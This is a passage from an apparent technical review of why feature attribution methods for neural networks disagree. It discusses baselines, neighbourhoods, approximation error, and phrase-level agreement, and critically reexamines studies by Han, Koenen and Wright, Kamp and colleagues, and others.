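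Recent work on vision transformers mostly compares the methods' test results rather than their maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks, including several kinds of transformer, and found that attention rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly. In earlier tests on ViT-B/16, rollout beat integrated gradients at ranking bird parts but did not beat it in the AttnLRP developers' removal test.

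*Does Explainability Transfer?* also found that faithfulness correlation barely distinguishes the methods. This measure is the correlation between the total score of a random set of features and the change in output when that set is removed. *HiLRP* (2026) reports the same problem on modern vision transformers for its own method and 14 existing ones. All the correlations lay between −0.072 and +0.085, and the differences were within the noise.

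*HiLRP* attributes this to the models, whose outputs barely change when a region is missing. That can't be true of every vision transformer, since the AttnLRP developers' removal test separated methods clearly on ViT-B/16. *HiLRP* proposes judging methods by conservation and by agreement with Shapley values instead. Its own method is built to satisfy conservation, so that test favours it. Baniecki and colleagues likewise reported test results for methods on the vision–language models CLIP and SigLIP-2, but these don't show how often two methods highlight the same patches.

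For decoder-only language models, two 2026 evaluations give conflicting results for ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. Pramanik and Bastian report that it consistently came second to their own method, HETA, while integrated gradients and attention often had low or negative scores on Soft-NS. The original Soft-NS formula can't give negative results, so they must be using a different scale. In Huang and Chan's tests, ReAGent came last among the attribution methods on the corrected version of Soft-NS, for both Llama and Mistral. In both papers, the researchers' own method came first on at least one of the main measures.

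## Why do methods disagree, and does grouping help?

Two attributions for the same output can differ because the methods measure different things, use different baselines or consider different changes to the input. They can also differ because one method poorly estimates the quantity it is meant to measure, and only this kind of difference is an error by the method's own standard. Grouping might reduce disagreement if methods tend to pick different words from the same phrase, but methods are also more likely to agree by chance when the units are larger.

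### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear function g to the model f around one input x₀. Each method chooses the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ in which changes they consider (the neighbourhood) and in whether they match outputs or slopes.

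The saturated function from earlier shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Its output is 0 for inputs below 0, rises to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Changes considered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | tiny changes | 0 |
| Gradient times input | shrinking the input very slightly | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | random noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.14 |
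| Integrated gradients | every point between the input and zero | 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out | keeping or removing the input | 1 |

Every score in the table is a correct calculation. With several features, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out can also differ because they give different weights to the possible masks.

Han and colleagues prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that an explanation fitted to one neighbourhood must do badly in some other neighbourhood unless the model is linear. This is because, if no linear function matches the model everywhere, any explanation has a large error at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. But that input may be far from anything a user cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails on realistic changes.

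In their experiments, they compared seven methods for explaining a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 variables. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the other five methods formed a second cluster. They then tested each method by changing the features it ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output. Which methods did best depended on how the features were changed. The second cluster did best when the features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added.

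Han and colleagues also recommend choosing methods that recover a linear model's weights exactly. On continuous data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do this, while integrated gradients, LIME and the other methods return each weight multiplied by its input. This criterion therefore favours sensitivities over contributions, although both are correct in the earlier investment example.

### Different baselines

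Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement comes from how methods measure effects. They trained networks on artificial data for which they knew each feature's true effect, and sorted the methods into four groups:

- methods that measure sensitivity, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad
- methods with a built-in reference point, usually zero, such as gradient times input
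- methods with a baseline that the user chooses, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT
- methods that average over many baselines to estimate Shapley values.

The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a model adds two features, x₁ and x₂, whose averages are 0 and 2. For an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5, a baseline of zero gives scores of 1 and 2.5, so x₂ ranks first. If the baseline is each feature's average, the scores are 1 and 0.5, and x₁ ranks first. Across inputs, however, the two scores for x₂ always differ by 2, so they are perfectly correlated.

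Koenen and Wright therefore compared each feature's scores across 1,000 inputs instead of ranking the features within one input. Scores from the methods with a chosen baseline and from the Shapley methods correlated strongly with the true effects. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones. For continuous features, the sensitivity methods' correlations were scattered around zero. When the researchers centred the data so that zero was also the average, most methods outside the sensitivity group agreed.

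The sensitivity methods were much better at identifying which features were relevant. When only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, the plain gradient separated those 10 from the others almost perfectly for linear effects and for categories. A method that measures contribution can miss a relevant feature whose value equals the baseline, because the feature's score is then close to zero.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their conclusion is convincing for their simulations, but these used simple networks and data in which the features were independent and their effects added up. Changing the baseline for such a model only shifts each feature's scores by a constant. In a transformer, where tokens interact, a new baseline can also change how much one token's score depends on the others.

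Different baselines also can't explain all the disagreement on transformers. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for every method that needed one. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both try to divide up the same difference in output, but they still agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the LSTM.

A method's settings can matter just as much as the choice of method, as the baseline for integrated gradients did in the planted-shortcut tests. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, therefore also counts differences between settings of one method as disagreement.

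### Checking for a real conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating disagreements:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score units of the same size.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses much more computation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the settings match and approximation error doesn't explain the difference.

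*GRANITE* (2026) similarly treats two explanations as comparable only if they explain the same behaviour and both score single features or both score groups. Any remaining disagreement comes from how the methods mask features or handle interactions. Masking alone can cause disagreement when features are related, even if the model just adds them up. This can happen, for instance, if one method fills in missing features from the remaining ones and the other doesn't.

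Sarpong and Commey go too far when they state the stronger principle that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model. Such a disagreement can reveal something about the model if we know exactly how the two calculations differ. In the "never fails" example, "never" has a leave-one-out score of +2 and a Shapley value of +0.5. These scores would be equal if the two words' effects added up, so the gap shows that the words interact.

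The third step of the protocol matters because many methods rely on random samples. Suppose we estimate the Shapley value of "never" by sampling orders. Its effect is −1 in half of them and +2 in the other half, so its true value is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 25 sampled orders, the standard error is 1.5/√25 = 0.3, and a score of 0.2 or 0.8 would not be surprising. Two runs of the same method can therefore rank words differently if the words' true scores are close. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

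We can't expect a method's scores to match another method's much better than they match its own when it is rerun with a different random seed. Neely and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masked copies of each text, and the texts had up to 240 tokens. Fitting that many scores to 1,000 outputs leaves considerable room for noise, so some of LIME's disagreement with other methods may come from that noise.

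Approximation error is not always random. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so Neely and colleagues were surprised by how little the two methods agreed on DistilBERT. If both use the same value function, at least one must be far from the true ranking, though the errors may be mostly among unimportant tokens.

### Determiners and nouns

Methods may also agree about which phrase matters but pick different words within it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared methods on a DistilBERT model that decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. The methods were Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and two versions of integrated gradients, only one of which multiplies by the input at the end, much like the formula given earlier.

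Most earlier comparisons used a fixed number of top-scoring tokens. Kamp and colleagues let the number vary by selecting only peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the average for the text. For example, if six tokens score 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.25 and the peaks are the second and fifth tokens, whereas the two highest scores belong to the second and third.

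The peak rule raised mean agreement over always taking the top four by 0.02 for gradient times input and by 0.01 for integrated gradients without the multiplication. It brought no improvement over any fixed number above five. The small gains may come partly from selecting more tokens, because the rule selected an average of 7.3 for this version of integrated gradients, and longer selections overlap more by chance.

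A follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), found that methods give high scores to different kinds of words. Punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients. The top tokens from the other three methods were closer in kind to the words people had marked as important. Of 36 statistical comparisons between these two groups, 25 showed a significant difference, but no comparison within a group did.

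Kamp and colleagues then examined 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of those. They describe this as a systematic alternation between the two words. But gradient times input selected 60% of the words in these phrases, or 1.2 words per phrase, so it must have selected both words in about a fifth of them. It therefore selected the determiner without the noun in only about a quarter of the phrases.

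The researchers had also chosen phrases in which both methods, as well as LIME and Partition SHAP, selected at least one word, so agreement on the phrase was guaranteed. The example shows that different word preferences can hide agreement on a phrase, but not how often this happens.

### Agreement above chance

To measure agreement on phrases, Kamp and colleagues used software to divide each text into short, non-overlapping phrases. An average text had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. They counted a phrase as selected if a method selected at least one of its tokens, and calculated

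agreement = Σ r(w) / (number of units selected by at least one method)

where r(w) is the share of methods that selected unit w. For two methods, this is the same as (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, so it can't fall below 0.5 even when they have nothing in common.

Averaged over all pairs of methods, agreement was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases, compared with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57. From this comparison, Kamp and colleagues conclude that methods agree more on phrases. The corresponding Jaccard indices are 0.22 for tokens and 0.38 for phrases.

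The comparison is unfair because the chance levels assume that every method selects four tokens, while the agreement figures come from the peak rule, which usually selects more. The peak rule raised the average number of selected phrases from 3.6 to 6.5 for gradient times input, and from 3.7 to 6.9 for integrated gradients without the multiplication.

The same paper reports a better baseline. Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied the peak rule again and measured agreement with the original selection. Averaged over the six methods, this chance agreement was 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases. Actual agreement is therefore about 0.03 above chance in both cases, and higher chance agreement explains nearly all of the rise from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases.

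The results for individual methods show the same pattern. The table shows each method's agreement with its closest partner, minus that method's chance level. The first two columns use the original peak rule, and the last two use a stricter one that compares each peak with the average of only the positive scores.

| Method | Tokens | Phrases | Tokens, stricter rule | Phrases, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
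| Partition SHAP | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, with multiplication | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, without multiplication | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the original rule, no method has a larger margin above chance on phrases than on tokens. With the stricter rule, two of the weakest methods gain 0.02 on phrases and the others lose 0.02 to 0.04. Chance agreement is higher on phrases, which leaves less room above it, so the lower margins don't mean that phrases make agreement worse. For example, Partition SHAP's margin under the original rule is half of the available room on both tokens and phrases.

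Kamp and colleagues recommend the stricter rule because, they say, every method's agreement with the others is then above chance. But for several methods, the lowest agreement with another method is only at chance level. On tokens, for example, LIME's lowest score is 0.55, which is also its chance level.

Merging units always raises agreement between methods, even if the groups are arbitrary, and agreement would reach 1 if we treated the whole text as one phrase. One could test whether real phrases matter by randomly dividing the same texts into groups of neighbouring tokens with the same lengths as the phrases. Clearly higher agreement on the real phrases would be evidence that the methods identify the same phrases as important.

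### Scoring whole groups

Counting a phrase as selected when one of its tokens is selected doesn't measure the phrase's own effect. Scoring each phrase as a single unit does, and it could reduce disagreement because methods no longer have to divide credit for interactions between words in the same phrase. For "never fails", leave-one-out and the Shapley value give the individual words different scores only because they credit the interaction between the two words differently. Both give the whole phrase +1.

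This works only if the words that interact are in the same group. In the earlier example with three necessary sentences in two documents, each document had a removal effect of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/2, because the interacting sentences were split between the two documents.

Masking whole units can also make a single method more reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares two ways of scoring words in recordings. On tasks where words were the natural unit, adding up the scores of small pieces of audio gave a reliability of at most 0.6. Masking whole words was much more reliable and reduced the influence of how the model represented the audio. Unreliable scores make it harder for different methods to agree, though reliable scores don't guarantee agreement.

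*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) claims that the choice of unit to score can matter more than the choice of method for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, where the evidence is spread over the whole picture. Two methods that scored single tokens located the evidence poorly, so the paper's method blurs one superpixel at a time and measures the drop in the logit. This is consistent with redundancy, since neighbouring patches may carry the same evidence. The result may not hold for images in which a single small detail determines the class.

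The choice of groups can also cause disagreement. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of SHAP that divided the same pictures into different regions, and the heat maps changed visibly. Two people could therefore use the same attribution method on the same model and get different maps. Maps from different methods will look more alike if the methods use the same regions, because the maps then share the same boundaries. The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, described earlier, came from a comparison that used shared regions.

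Comparing a method that scores groups with one that scores single pixels also requires choosing how to combine the pixel scores into group scores. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of models that read documents, adds up the fine-grained scores within each group and then scales down the totals of larger groups. Like averaging, this prevents large groups from ranking highest just because of their size. But removing a group measures its total effect, so scaled scores may disagree with removal scores solely because of the scaling.

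### Agreement as evidence

Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, by analogy with science, where a finding is more credible if different procedures confirm it. They therefore speculate that gradient times input and integrated gradients without the multiplication were among the less faithful methods in their study.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose two methods each identify the most important of 20 tokens 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 tokens, they are right 99% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time, so the second method adds no information.

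Partition SHAP and LIME had the highest agreement in both studies by Kamp and colleagues. Both methods mask tokens and rerun the model, so a misleading response to masks would affect both. The plain gradient's agreement with one of them (0.68, against a chance level of 0.56) is more convincing because the gradient needs no masked text. But this agreement shows only that the two methods often pick the same tokens, not that they get the sign or size of the effect right.

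Methods can also agree because their calculations are similar, in which case the agreement is not independent confirmation. Neely and colleagues note that integrated gradients agrees with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because the second method in each pair builds on the first. In the experiment that steered features inside GPT-2, three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other than any of them did with the measured effects.

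Another reason not to judge methods by agreement, according to Neely and colleagues, is that a single correct ranking may not exist. If two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no good reason to rank one word above the other. Two faithful methods could put the words in opposite orders, and a rank correlation would count this as disagreement. Neely and colleagues suggest testing methods on artificial data with one correct ranking.

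Their objection applies most strongly to using agreement to choose the best method. A majority vote favors whichever kind of method is most common in the comparison. For the saturated function at the start of this section, the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad give scores near zero, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out give 1. By majority vote among these five, the input would hardly matter, although removing it changes the output from 1 to 0.
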